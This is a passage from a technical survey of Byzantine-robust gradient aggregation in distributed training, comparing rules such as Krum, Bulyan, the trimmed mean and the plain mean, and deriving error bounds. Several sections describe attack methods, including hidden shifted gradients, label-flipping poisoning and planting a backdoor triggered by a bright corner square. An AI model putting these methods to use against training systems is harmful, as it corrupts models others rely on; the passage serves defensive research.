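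Baruch and colleagues report accuracy drops of 28% to 66% on CIFAR-10, with about a fifth of the workers faulty and a shift of one standard deviation. These must be relative drops, since the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without faults. The last column is calculated on that basis.

| Rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
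| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Their "trimmed mean" averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median, as Bulyan's last step does, so it resembles the mean around the median more than it resembles the usual trimmed mean.

The plain mean did best because it dilutes the error. If a fifth of the workers are off by one standard deviation, the mean of all workers is off by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum passes on the whole error when it selects a faulty vector. Its accuracy was almost the same as the 20.9% in another test in the same paper, where all 51 workers shifted their values by one standard deviation.

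Krum selects the faulty vectors because their scores are lower. With independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2d. A vector that is one standard deviation from the honest mean in every parameter is also about 2d from each honest vector. With ten faulty workers, Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest vector therefore scores about 78d, while a faulty one has nine identical copies at distance zero and scores about 60d.

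This model is too simple to explain the test with handwritten digits, in which 12 workers shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations. It predicts a score of about 84d for a faulty vector and 74d for an honest one, but Krum, which selects the vector with the lowest score, still selected the faulty ones. The noise in a real network is probably less regular than the model assumes.

Bulyan may do worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage can increase the proportion of faulty vectors. With 12 faulty workers among 51, this stage selects 27 vectors. If all 12 faulty vectors are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44% before the server computes the median.

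The experiment used small networks, and 59.6% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10. But Karimireddy and colleagues later found a significant drop with a stronger network too, under every robust rule they tested without momentum.

### More recent comparisons

Researchers now often test an aggregation rule against several kinds of fault. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) covers nine attacks and fourteen rules, including the plain mean and an ideal rule, in a network where two of the ten workers are faulty. The attacks include random noise, reversed gradients, and both attacks from 2019. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* also uses the two 2019 attacks, but searches for the most harmful strength instead of fixing it in advance.

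*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) compares the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum in combination with different optimisers, the methods that turn gradients into updates. The paper's own optimiser, Byz-NSGDM, uses momentum and normalised updates. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Fault | Task | Optimiser | Result across the three rules |
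|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradients | Digits | Baseline | 76.5–78.8% accuracy |
| Reversed gradients | Digits | Baseline with decay | 81.8% accuracy |
| Reversed gradients | Digits | Byz-NSGDM | 86.0–86.1% accuracy |
| False labels, or copies of an honest worker | Digits | All three | 88–96% accuracy |
| Small shared shift, as in *A Little Is Enough* | Language model | Byz-NSGDM | Perplexity of 10.59 (geometric median), 10.66 (median) and 10.73 (Krum) |

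With reversed gradients, changing the optimiser raised accuracy by up to ten points, while the three rules differed by at most about two. The rules also gave similar results under the small shared shift, and the gaps between them are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Krum's large disadvantage in 2019 may therefore depend on the rest of the training method. But the digit results do not show whether hidden faults are less harmful than distant ones, because reversed gradients can also lie among the honest ones late in training, and copying an honest worker is a mild form of hidden fault.

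*A Seesaw Model Attack Algorithm for Distributed Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) ranks the aggregation rules in the same order as Baruch and colleagues did. Under hidden faults, digit recognition accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.4% with the plain mean, 97.8% with the median and 97.0% with Krum. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives inconsistent numbers of workers and reports a loss of 3.5 points for Krum, although its accuracies imply 2.5.

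Faulty workers can do similar damage without fabricating gradients. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker changes only the labels of some training examples, and the workers compute real gradients on them. False labels chosen to defeat the plain mean also reduced accuracy under two robust rules, almost as much as the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did. Random false labels did less harm, so the damage came from errors that pushed in a consistent direction.

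### How far a small honest spread limits the harm

Hidden faults cannot do much harm in a single step if the honest gradients are close together, because a rule with robustness coefficient κ has a squared error of at most κ times the honest variance. Honest workers can therefore reduce the harm by using larger batches. Making batches four times as large halves the noise, so a bias b hidden within it must also halve, and the excess loss b²/(2μ) falls to a quarter.

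A given batch size limits the harm less when the loss is nearly flat in some direction. If μ falls from 1 to 0.01, workers need batches a hundred times as large to keep the excess loss the same. Larger batches also don't remove differences between workers' data.

Small errors also add up across parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with curvature 1, and the faulty workers bias each one by 0.001. The excess loss is 0.0000005 per parameter, or 0.5 in total.

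A model with a small average loss can still make serious errors on particular inputs. Baruch and colleagues also used hidden faults to plant backdoors, which make a model give a chosen wrong answer for certain inputs. They limited the faulty workers to much smaller shifts than in their other tests. In one test, the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, the model gave the attackers' answer for at least 99.9% of images with the square, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

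## Why no fixed rule is best under both assumptions

Suppose a server receives nine values for one parameter and knows that three of the workers are faulty:

0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4

These values come from case B, where only the weak assumption held. Three of the four workers that sent 0.6 were faulty, and the honest mean was 1.0.

The same list could arise if the workers that sent 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 were faulty. The honest values would then be 0.6 four times, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.683. Every honest value would be within 0.2 of the list's median, 0.8, and every faulty value would be at least 0.3 away, as the strong assumption requires.

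The argument against a single best rule has four steps:

1. A fixed rule computes its output only from f and the values the server receives.
2. The server receives the same nine values whether the faulty workers sent 0.6 or the three highest values.
3. The rule therefore returns the same output in both cases.
4. The honest mean is 1.0 in one case and 0.683 in the other, so the output is wrong in at least one of them.

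The two errors add up to at least 0.317, the distance between the two honest means. For outputs between 0.683 and 1.0, any change that reduces one error increases the other by the same amount.

Faulty workers can hide copying by adding a little noise to each copy, as the simulated attackers do in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (Wu and Shi, 2026). Without this noise, step 2 may seem doubtful because the example contains identical values. Wu and colleagues assume that honest gradients come from a normal distribution, and four independent draws would not all equal 0.6, so the server could suspect copying.

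Wu and Shi also prove a general version of the argument for any n ≥ 3 workers and any known number of faults f < n/2. In the smallest case, three workers send −a, 0 and a, and one is faulty. The honest mean is −a/2 if the third worker is faulty and a/2 if the first is, so any output is wrong by at least a/2 in one of the two cases. In general, this error is at least a/(n − f), and a can be as large as we like.

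The proof assumes that honest workers report exact values, so larger batches would not help. Having each worker describe its entire data distribution would not help either, because a faulty worker can describe data that would produce its false value. Choosing at random also does not help. If the server chose 0.683 or 1.0 with equal probability, its expected error would be 0.158 in both cases, and no random rule can make the larger of the two expected errors smaller.

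The proof requires that honest workers' true values can differ by any amount, so it does not apply if all honest workers share one true value, as Wu and Shi assume for their own method.

### What exactness under the strong assumption requires

For any list of nine numbers, we can label the six nearest the median as honest and the other three as faulty. Unless two numbers tie for sixth place, this labelling satisfies the strong assumption's condition on distances, and no other labelling does. (Wu and colleagues also require the median to be close to the true mean, but the server cannot check this.)

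A rule that is exact whenever the faults are farther from the median than the honest values must therefore return the mean around the median, which is the average of the six values nearest the median, for every such list. If we require exactness in the strong case, we can't also improve the rule for hidden faults. In the example, the rule must return 0.683, which is 0.317 too low if three of the workers that sent 0.6 were faulty.

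### The smallest worst error

If any three of the nine workers may be faulty, the honest mean lies between 0.683, the average of the six smallest values, and 1.0, the average of the six largest. The midpoint, 0.842, is therefore at most 0.158 from the honest mean. No other output has a smaller worst-case error, but the midpoint does not equal the honest mean in either of the two cases above.

For one parameter, the smallest worst error is

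(sum of the f largest values − sum of the f smallest values) / (2(n − f)).

Here that is (3.7 − 1.8)/12 = 0.158. If the server knew that only one worker was faulty, it would be (1.4 − 0.6)/16 = 0.05.

| Rule | Output | Error if three of the 0.6s are faulty | Error if 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Plain mean | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.183 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.117 |
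| Trimmed mean (b = 3) | 0.767 | 0.233 | 0.083 |
| Mean around the median | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Krum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.083 |

Some rules are still better than others. Krum's output of 0.6 is below every possible honest mean, so an output of 0.683 would be closer to the honest mean no matter which three workers were faulty.

With several parameters, each possible set of honest workers gives a mean vector. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) shows that the best output is the centre of the smallest ball containing all these vectors. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) judge rules by comparing their error with the radius of this ball. A rule that averages some n − f of the received vectors has an error of at most twice the radius, since its output and the honest mean both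 lie in the ball.

Any rule that is exact whenever all honest workers agree must, on some inputs, have at least twice the smallest possible worst-case error. Suppose up to three of nine workers may be faulty, and six send 0 while three send 1. If the three that sent 1 are faulty, the honest workers agree and the rule must return 0. If three of the workers that sent 0 are faulty instead, the honest mean is 0.5, but the rule receives the same values and still returns 0, an error of 0.5. Returning the midpoint of the possible means, 0.25, would be off by at most 0.25.

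Averaging the set of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter achieves this factor of two, so a rule can be exact when honest workers agree while at most doubling the worst error. Wu and colleagues ask whether one rule can work under both assumptions. One still could if "work" means keeping the error small enough for training to succeed, rather than being the most accurate rule in each case.

### Why the midpoint is a poor rule for distant faults

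In case A, three workers sent −50 and the other six sent values between 0.6 and 1.4. The possible honest means range from −24.6 to 1.0, so their midpoint is −11.8. The midpoint is almost as bad an estimate as the plain mean of −16, while the mean around the median recovers the honest mean of 1.0.

The midpoint fails because it is calculated to guard equally against every possible choice of faulty workers, including those in which all three workers that sent −50 are honest. Cambus and colleagues point out that faulty workers can move the centre of the ball arbitrarily far, so they combine this measure with other conditions, such as requiring the output to stay within the range of honest values in every coordinate.

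An example with six workers, one of which may be faulty, illustrates the measure. Five vectors stay fixed, and the ball shrinks as the sixth moves towards them. The radius never reaches zero, because any of the other five could be the faulty one.

Training with the centre was also slow in their test without faults. It took 40,000 rounds to reach just over 77% accuracy on handwritten digits, and needed far more rounds than training with the other two rules they tried.

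### Sneak and siege attacks

*Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument with vectors in a plane. In its figure, seven of the eleven workers are honest and four are faulty, although the server allows for five faults. The honest workers' vectors have their mean at (0, 0).

- In a sneak attack, the four faulty vectors lie inside the convex hull of the honest ones, but to one side, so they bias the average.
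- In a siege attack, the four faulty vectors lie around the honest ones and pull the average from outside.

Yi and colleagues propose a different rule for each attack. For a siege, the server finds a tight cluster of n − f vectors and averages them (inner averaging). For a sneak attack, it assumes the hidden faults are bunched together, so it finds a tight cluster of f vectors and averages the rest (outer averaging). For our nine values, inner averaging returns 0.683 and outer averaging returns 1.0, so each is exact in one of the two cases.

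Yi and colleagues argue that without labels, a rule cannot distinguish the two attacks unless the range or the variance of the honest vectors is known. They also claim that any rule that beats the plain mean in one case has a larger error than the plain mean in the other.

This claim needs two unstated conditions. First, the received vectors must be the same in both cases while the honest means differ. Both drawings put the honest mean at (0, 0), so the vectors can match only if we shift one drawing. If the honest means were also the same, any output would have the same error in both cases. Second, the plain mean must lie on the straight line between the two possible honest means, as it does for the nine values, where 0.867 lies between 0.683 and 1.0.

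With more than one parameter, the plain mean may lie off the line through two possible honest means. Suppose three workers send (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and one is faulty. The honest mean is (1.5, 1.5) if the first worker is faulty and (−1.5, 1.5) if the second is. The plain mean, (0, 1), has an error of 1.58 in both cases. A rule that returned (0, 1.5) would reduce the error to 1.5 in both.

But that rule would do worse than the plain mean if the third worker were faulty. The honest mean would then be (0, 0), and the rule's error would be 1.5, compared with 1 for the plain mean. More generally, for any set of vectors, no other output is closer than the plain mean to every possible honest mean. If there were such an output, all the possible honest means would lie on its side of the boundary halfway between it and the plain mean, and so would their average. But their average is the plain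 mean, which lies on the other side.

This result matters little in practice when the cases that favour the plain mean are implausible. In case A, the plain mean of −16 is closer to the honest mean than 1.0 is only if at least one worker that sent −50 is honest.

Experiments by Yi and colleagues show a similar reversal between rules. Yi and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten letters and digits with 35 workers, seven of them faulty, and all workers had the same data distribution. In one attack, the faulty workers sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.1. In another, they sent much longer vectors pointing roughly opposite to the honest mean.

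| Rule | Accuracy with short reversed vectors | Accuracy with long reversed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81% | 0% |
| Geometric median | 79% | 5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49% | 5% |
| Krum | 30% | 52% |

The short vectors hardly affect the plain mean, because it still points in the right direction and keeps (28 − 0.7)/35 = 78% of its length. The long vectors reverse the mean's direction. Krum's 52% is close to what it reached under milder attacks, so the long vectors seem to have harmed it little. These results are consistent with the argument but do not prove it, since the server received different vectors in the two tests.

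### Limited and unlimited harm

A designer might accept the argument and still guard mainly against distant faults. Yi and colleagues note that most existing methods do this, because a siege attack can add unlimited bias, while the variance among honest workers limits the bias from a sneak attack.

This is a good reason to reject the plain mean if workers can send anything, but it does not help us choose between the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the mean around the median, which all limit the harm from distant faults. Limiting the error in one step also does not make hidden faults harmless, because they can bias every step in the same direction. Yi and colleagues add that when workers hold different data, the guarantees depend heavily on the loss being smooth, which may not be true for deep networks.

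The robustness coefficient offers a compromise, because it compares the error with the spread of the honest values. In the nine-value example, the honest standard deviation is 0.265 if three of the 0.6s are faulty and 0.121 if the three highest values are faulty. The server minimizes the worse of the two relative errors by returning about 0.783, which is 0.82 standard deviations from the honest mean in either case. This value is between the trimmed mean (0.767) and the median (0.8).

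For case A, the same method gives about 0.74, compared with −11.8 for the midpoint. The output no longer follows the distant faults, because an honest group that included −50 would have such a large spread that the measure would allow a large error. The estimate is still about one standard deviation from the honest mean of 1.0, so the compromise is no longer exact when the faults are obvious.

If something else limits the faults, the plain mean may be the better choice. Peng and colleagues prove that when the only faults are wrong labels and the workers' data differ enough, the plain mean achieves the best possible order of error after training. They suggest that researchers reconsider which applications need robust rules.

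### What a limit on honest differences can rule out

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) argues that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless the differences between honest workers are limited. Such a limit can settle some ambiguous cases. If the server knew that the honest standard deviation was at most 0.2, it could rule out an honest mean of 1.0, because the standard deviation would then be 0.265.

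But an upper limit on the spread of honest values can only rule out groups that are too spread out, so it can't show that the tight group is the faulty one. To reject the case where the highest three values are faulty, the server would need to know that honest values usually differ by more than 0.121. Yi and colleagues' condition is therefore about knowing the actual range or variance, whereas researchers usually assume only an upper limit on it.

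### When one case is likelier

Suppose the server knows that the probability of hidden faults at 0.6 is p, and the only alternative is that the three highest values are faulty. The output with the smallest expected squared error is

0.683 + 0.317p.

If p is 0.2, the server should return about 0.747. The median's output of 0.8 would be best if p were 0.37, and the plain mean's output would be best if p were 0.58. If the server minimised the expected distance instead of the expected squared distance, it should return the honest mean of the more likely case. For any p below one half, that is 0.683, which is also the output of the mean around the median.

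An operator is more likely to have this knowledge about accidents than about attacks. A hardware fault that flips a leading bit will often produce an enormous number, and three broken machines are unlikely to agree on a value inside the honest range. The operator could use past failures to estimate how often such faults occur. But an attacker who knows the rule can choose whichever kind of fault the rule handles worse, so p depends on the rule. Yi and colleagues describe each round as a zero-sum game between the faulty workers and the rule, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

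### Past rounds and trusted data

Earlier gradients can help separate the two cases if all honest workers draw from the same data. Suppose the honest mean is 1.0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.265, and the faulty workers send 0.6 at every step. After 100 steps, an honest worker's average should be within a few hundredths of 1.0, while a faulty worker's average is still 0.6, a gap of about fifteen times the remaining noise.

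This does not work if the honest workers' data differ. The workers that sent 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 might send high values at every step because they are faulty, or because they hold unusual data. This is why more training does not reduce the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* proves a similar bound using two training problems with different minima and a robust rule that returns the same result for both at every step. The proof only needs one such rule to exist, so the bound limits guarantees that cover every rule of that kind, but a particular rule might do better.

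Trusted data removes the ambiguity more directly. If the gradient of a single example has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 160 trusted examples has a standard error of about 0.08. The two possible honest means are four standard errors apart, so the server could usually tell which is right. It would have to repeat the calculation as the model changed, and its data would have to resemble the honest workers' data. In Yi and colleagues' two-phase method, the workers instead choose between the inner and outer averages by testing both resulting models on fresh data. Both approaches are consistent with the argument because they give the server information beyond the n vectors and f.

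## What protection costs when faults are mild or absent

A rule that can ignore faulty workers will sometimes ignore honest ones, even when no worker is faulty. The server may then average fewer gradients, which leaves more sampling noise in the update. The update may also shift away from the honest mean in the same direction at every step.

More training can make up for the extra noise, but it does not remove a consistent shift. El-Mhamdi and colleagues noted in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) that Krum may need up to n times as many steps as averaging when none of the n workers is faulty, because it uses only one of the n gradients. With fifty workers, Krum could need fifty times as many steps, while a rule that averaged 45 of the fifty gradients would, by the same reckoning, need only about 11% more.

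### The error that remains when every worker is honest

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error when no workers are faulty rises with q, the assumed number of faults, which is the number the rule can tolerate.

Suppose fifty honest phones train a language model with one parameter. Forty-five have Portuguese-speaking owners and send 0, and five have Finnish-speaking owners and send 1. The honest mean is 0.1. But a rule that tolerates five faults must ignore the Finnish speakers and return 0, because the five phones that sent 1 could be faulty and the other 45 agree exactly.

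The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance of the fifty values is 0.09, so the squared error is 0.111 times the variance. With q workers at 1 and n − q at 0, the same calculation gives

squared error ≥ q/(n − q) · variance of the honest gradients.

The bound holds for every rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ for q faults, since any such rule must return the honest workers' shared gradient whenever n − q of them agree. But the bound covers only the worst case. If the honest gradients are spread symmetrically, the trimmed mean discards about the same amount from each side, and most of the bias disappears.

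The trimmed mean's worst-case factor is exactly q/(n − q), so no rule can do better by this measure. For fifty workers, this factor is 0.11 if the server allows for five faults and 0.67 if it allows for twenty. The coordinate-wise median has a factor of 0.92 and the geometric median a factor of 1, however few faults the operator expects, because neither rule uses q. The operator therefore can't reduce their protection to gain accuracy.

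The error in each step also limits how accurate the trained model can be. In the earlier example, nine workers send x and a tenth sends x − 1, and a rule that tolerates one fault returns x at every step. Training therefore settles at 0 even if all ten workers are honest and the best parameter is 0.1. Yang and colleagues prove a tight worst-case bound of order q/(n − q) · G² on the squared length of the remaining gradient, where G limits the differences between workers' data. They give a similar tight bound on the excess loss for functions that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum.

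According to Deep Paper, a website that summarises research, they trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 without any faulty workers. A parameter α set how evenly the ten classes of photographs were divided among workers, with smaller values giving more uneven data. At α = 0.1, raising q from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from about 89% to about 40% with Multi-Krum, and to 10% with the trimmed mean, which is no better than guessing. These figures are second-hand, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

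Nearest-neighbour mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy to as much as 86%. The server first replaces each vector with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours, which brings the vectors closer together. But the best result came from a setting designed for only one fault. Each average then leaves out only one vector, so two workers sending huge values would contaminate every average. If the server instead mixes for q faults, the worst case stays the same, because the 45 phones that sent 0 have only each other as neighbours and their averages are still 0.

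The same effect appears outside training. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies auditors who pool their data to check whether a system treats two groups equally. With no dishonest auditors, the share of false "fair" verdicts on one data set rose from 20% to 35% as the trimmed mean discarded more values. The paper's explanation is that robust aggregation relies on honest auditors' values being close together, which they are not when the auditors' data differ.

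### Assuming too few or too many faults

An operator who expects some faults still has to choose q. In the earlier example with nine workers, three of which sent −50, the mean around the median recovered the honest mean of 1.0 because q was correctly set to 3. With q = 2, it would include one faulty value and return about −6.3. With q = 4, it would also drop the honest value 1.4 and return 0.92.

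Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out both kinds of mistake in general. ("Clients" are workers. In federated learning, they usually take several training steps on their own data before sending the server the total change.)

They prove that if q is below f, some rules that tolerate q faults can have unlimited error, and training can diverge. Their example is the trimmed mean. If f faulty workers all send huge values and the server drops only the q largest, f − q of them remain in the average. The result does not cover the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, which do not use q. The faulty values also have to be far from the honest ones to cause unlimited harm.

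If q is at least f, Chen and colleagues prove that any rule that tolerates q faults has

κ ≥ q/(n − f − q).

The proof idea is similar to the phone example. Let q workers send 1 and the other n − q send 0, so the rule must return 0. Suppose the f faulty workers are among those that sent 0. Then q honest workers sent 1 and n − f − q sent 0. Their values have mean q/(n − f) and variance q(n − f − q)/(n − f)², so the squared error divided by the variance is q/(n − f − q). The faulty workers can't be distinguished from the honest workers that sent 0, because they send the same value.

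The table gives this lower bound for fifty workers.

| Assumed number of faults, q | No faulty workers | Five faulty workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| 15 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 0.923 | 1.143 |

With five faulty workers, raising q, the number of faults the server allows for, from 5 to 20 makes the bound on the squared error 6.4 times as large. The error grows by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.35 to 0.89 honest standard deviations. As q approaches half of the workers, each additional fault allowed for raises the bound by more than the one before.

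Chen and colleagues show that Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing achieves the same rate, but with a constant of 84. With five faults and q = 5, this guarantees κ ≤ 10.5, while the lower bound is 0.125. The bounds show how the smallest possible κ grows with q, but constrain its actual value only loosely.

The corresponding bounds for training are q/(n − f − q) · G² on the squared gradient and that amount divided by 2μ on the excess loss, where μ is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant. Both are zero if the workers' data do not differ. The theorems also assume that honest workers compute full gradients, so the bounds leave out sampling noise.

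Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and sixteen workers. In some runs all the workers were honest, and in others four sent random noise with a mean of 0. The table shows accuracy for the most uneven data (α = 0.1) and the most even (α = 10).

| q | No faults, α = 0.1 | No faults, α = 10 | Four faults, α = 0.1 | Four faults, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
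| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four faults, assuming only three lowered accuracy by 43 points on uneven data and 50 points on even data. Assuming five lowered it by 4.8 points on uneven data and hardly at all on even data.

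With q = 3, one of the four random values can survive at the edge only when all four have the same sign. Because the noise falls on both sides of zero, this happens in only about one coordinate in eight, but that was apparently enough to ruin training.

On uneven data with q = 4, the model was more accurate with four faulty workers than with none (54.6% compared with 48.5%). This is probably because the server drops eight values per coordinate in both cases, so when four of them are noise, it discards only four honest values instead of eight. On even data, discarding honest values matters less, and the model was more accurate with no faulty workers.

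Accuracy also didn't fall in proportion to the bound. On uneven data without faults, more than half of the 22-point drop had occurred by q = 2, where the bound is 0.14, compared with 0.78 at q = 7. The drop also depends on the training method, since Yang and colleagues' trimmed mean reportedly lost much more accuracy with the same network and photographs. Chen and colleagues tested only one rule and one kind of fault, and noise of this size is easy to distinguish from most honest updates. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure the harm from assuming too few faults when the faults are hard to detect.

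### When the plain mean is better than a robust rule

If the only faults are wrong labels, q = 0 can be the best choice even when some workers are poisoned. Peng and colleagues compare the plain mean with robust rules using two bounds defined earlier, A on the distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest mean, and ξ on the same distance for an honest worker. The share of poisoned workers is δ.

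The poisoned workers shift the plain mean by at most δA. For a robust rule, the error is at most ρξ, where ρ is a constant that depends on the rule. No rule can have ρ below the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. The plain mean therefore has the better guarantee if

A/ξ < ρ/δ.

When a tenth of the workers are poisoned, ρ is at least 0.125, so if A is below 1.25ξ, the plain mean has a better guarantee by this measure than any robust rule can have. When four tenths are poisoned, ρ is at least 1, and the threshold for A rises to 2.5ξ.

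Peng and colleagues' main condition is that A is at most of the same order as ξ, which they expect when workers' data differ strongly. For softmax regression, a simple classifier, with K classes and non-negative inputs such as pixel values, they prove that neither A nor ξ needs to exceed 2√K times the length of the longest average input among the workers. When workers' data differ strongly, ξ comes close to this limit, so poisoned workers can be only slightly more unusual than honest ones.

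Under this condition, the squared gradient after training with the plain mean is of order δ²ξ². No rule in the comparison can guarantee a better order, because the lower bound covers the plain mean and all rules with a finite ρ. Apart from constants, the trimmed mean's bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when a tenth of the workers are poisoned and 25 when four tenths are. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the trimmed mean performs worse.

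The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed each digit's label b to 9 − b. In the other, it chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. Peng and colleagues compared the plain mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly discards the gradient farthest from the average, while LFighter groups the gradients and discards small, dense groups.

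- When all workers had the same kind of data, almost every method came close to training without an attack. The exception was the trimmed mean, which did worse on CIFAR-10 under the second attack.
- When data differed moderately, FABA and LFighter were the most accurate with softmax regression. With neural networks, the plain mean was among the best methods.
- When each worker held a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate, although every method fell short of training without an attack. With neural networks, the trimmed mean failed.

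The last setting is extreme because each worker holds only one of the ten classes, so no honest worker has correct examples of the poisoned worker's class. Even a perfect filter could not replace those examples, and a robust rule that also discards an honest worker may lose a second class.

Another test varied α and the share of labels that the poisoned worker changed. At α = 0.001, the plain mean was best whether the worker changed none, 40%, 70% or all of its labels. At α = 0.1, it was best except when the worker changed all of them. Peng and colleagues recommend the plain mean when workers' data differ enough, or when the disturbance from wrong labels is comparable to the differences between honest workers.

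The original theorems assume full gradients. In an extended version, Peng and colleagues add sampling noise and momentum and again prove matching upper and lower bounds. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean* (2026) extends the comparison to workers that communicate without a server and finds that a weighted mean can outperform robust rules there too.

All of this depends on the limit A, which does not hold for arbitrary vectors. Peng and colleagues prove that A exists for softmax regression, but for neural networks they only measured it during training. An attacker who can alter inputs as well as labels might produce much larger gradients.

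### Arbitrary faults and performance on new data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) also study poisoned workers in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. According to *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, they showed that poisoned data and arbitrary faults allow similar guarantees on how well the model fits the honest workers' data. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues, who do not claim that poisoning is harmless.

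*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* instead studies how well the model works on new data. It uses uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any example can change if one honest worker replaces one training example. A model that depends heavily on individual examples may fit its training data well but do badly on new data.

The table shows how much instability misbehaving workers add for convex losses, leaving out constants. The numbers in brackets are for fifty workers.

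| Number of misbehaving workers | Arbitrary faults | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Below n/3 (f = 5) | At most √(f/(n − f)) (0.33) | f/(n − f) (0.11) |
| From n/3 to a fixed margin below n/2 (f = 20) | √(f/(n − f)) (0.82) | f/(n − f) (0.67) |
| Close to n/2 (f = 24) | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) (3.5) | f/(n − f) (0.92) |

These rates are for SMEA, the rule that averages the n − f vectors with the smallest maximum variance. For arbitrary faults, the additional instability has an upper bound of order √κ under any robust rule, using the stricter version of κ. For poisoned data, the upper bound holds for any rule that averages n − f gradients. The lower bounds, and therefore the proven gap, apply only to SMEA.

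An example with fifteen workers shows how the attack on SMEA works. Five honest workers send 1, five honest workers send −1, and the five faulty workers send 2. The honest values have mean 0 and variance 1. But the five values of 2 and the five values of 1 together have a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA selects these ten and returns their mean, 1.5.

The faulty workers also observe what the honest ones send. If changing a single training example alters an honest gradient, they switch to sending an enormous number, which SMEA discards, and the model moves in a different direction. That one example therefore determines whether the model drifts by 1.5 times the step size at every step. Poisoned workers can't do this, because their data is chosen before training and they must then send the gradients correctly computed from it.

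Comparing fit alone does not show this difference, because fit measures only how accurately the server estimates the descent direction. In the worst case, both kinds of fault make that estimate similarly inaccurate.

When at least n/3 of the n workers misbehave, an arbitrary fault can cause a larger error on new data than any poisoning for some data distributions. The ratio between the two errors is at least on the order of 2 when n/3 workers misbehave, and √n/2 when close to n/2 do. Arbitrary faults also did more harm in a numerical test with fifteen workers, fewer than a third of them misbehaving, but it is not known whether the gap in this range is only a constant factor.

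The test used data constructed for the proof, with one example per worker, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is in ordinary training. Earlier theoretical work had found comparable error rates for the two kinds of fault when all honest workers draw from the same distribution.

### Choosing the assumed number of faults

The server cannot count the faulty workers, so choosing q partly means guessing how likely faults are. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* suggests narrowing the possible faults with zero-knowledge proofs, which let workers show that they computed an update from data they committed to in advance, without revealing the data. This excludes arbitrary vectors but not poisoned data. If the remaining faults are wrong labels and the workers' data differ strongly, the plain mean may be the better choice.

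If workers can still send anything, Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures give a rough idea of when protection is worthwhile. Suppose there are four faults with probability p and none otherwise. On the most uneven data, the expected accuracy is 65.6 − 55.6p with the plain mean and 48.5 + 6.1p with q = 4, so protection improves expected accuracy only if p is above about 28%. On the most even data, the threshold is about 3%. Making the workers' data more alike therefore makes protection worthwhile against much less likely faults.

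These thresholds give a collapse in accuracy the same weight whether or not anyone notices it. If distant faults reduce accuracy to 10%, the operator will probably notice and can restart training with a larger q. Hidden faults may reduce accuracy by only a few points or plant a backdoor, so the operator may not notice them.

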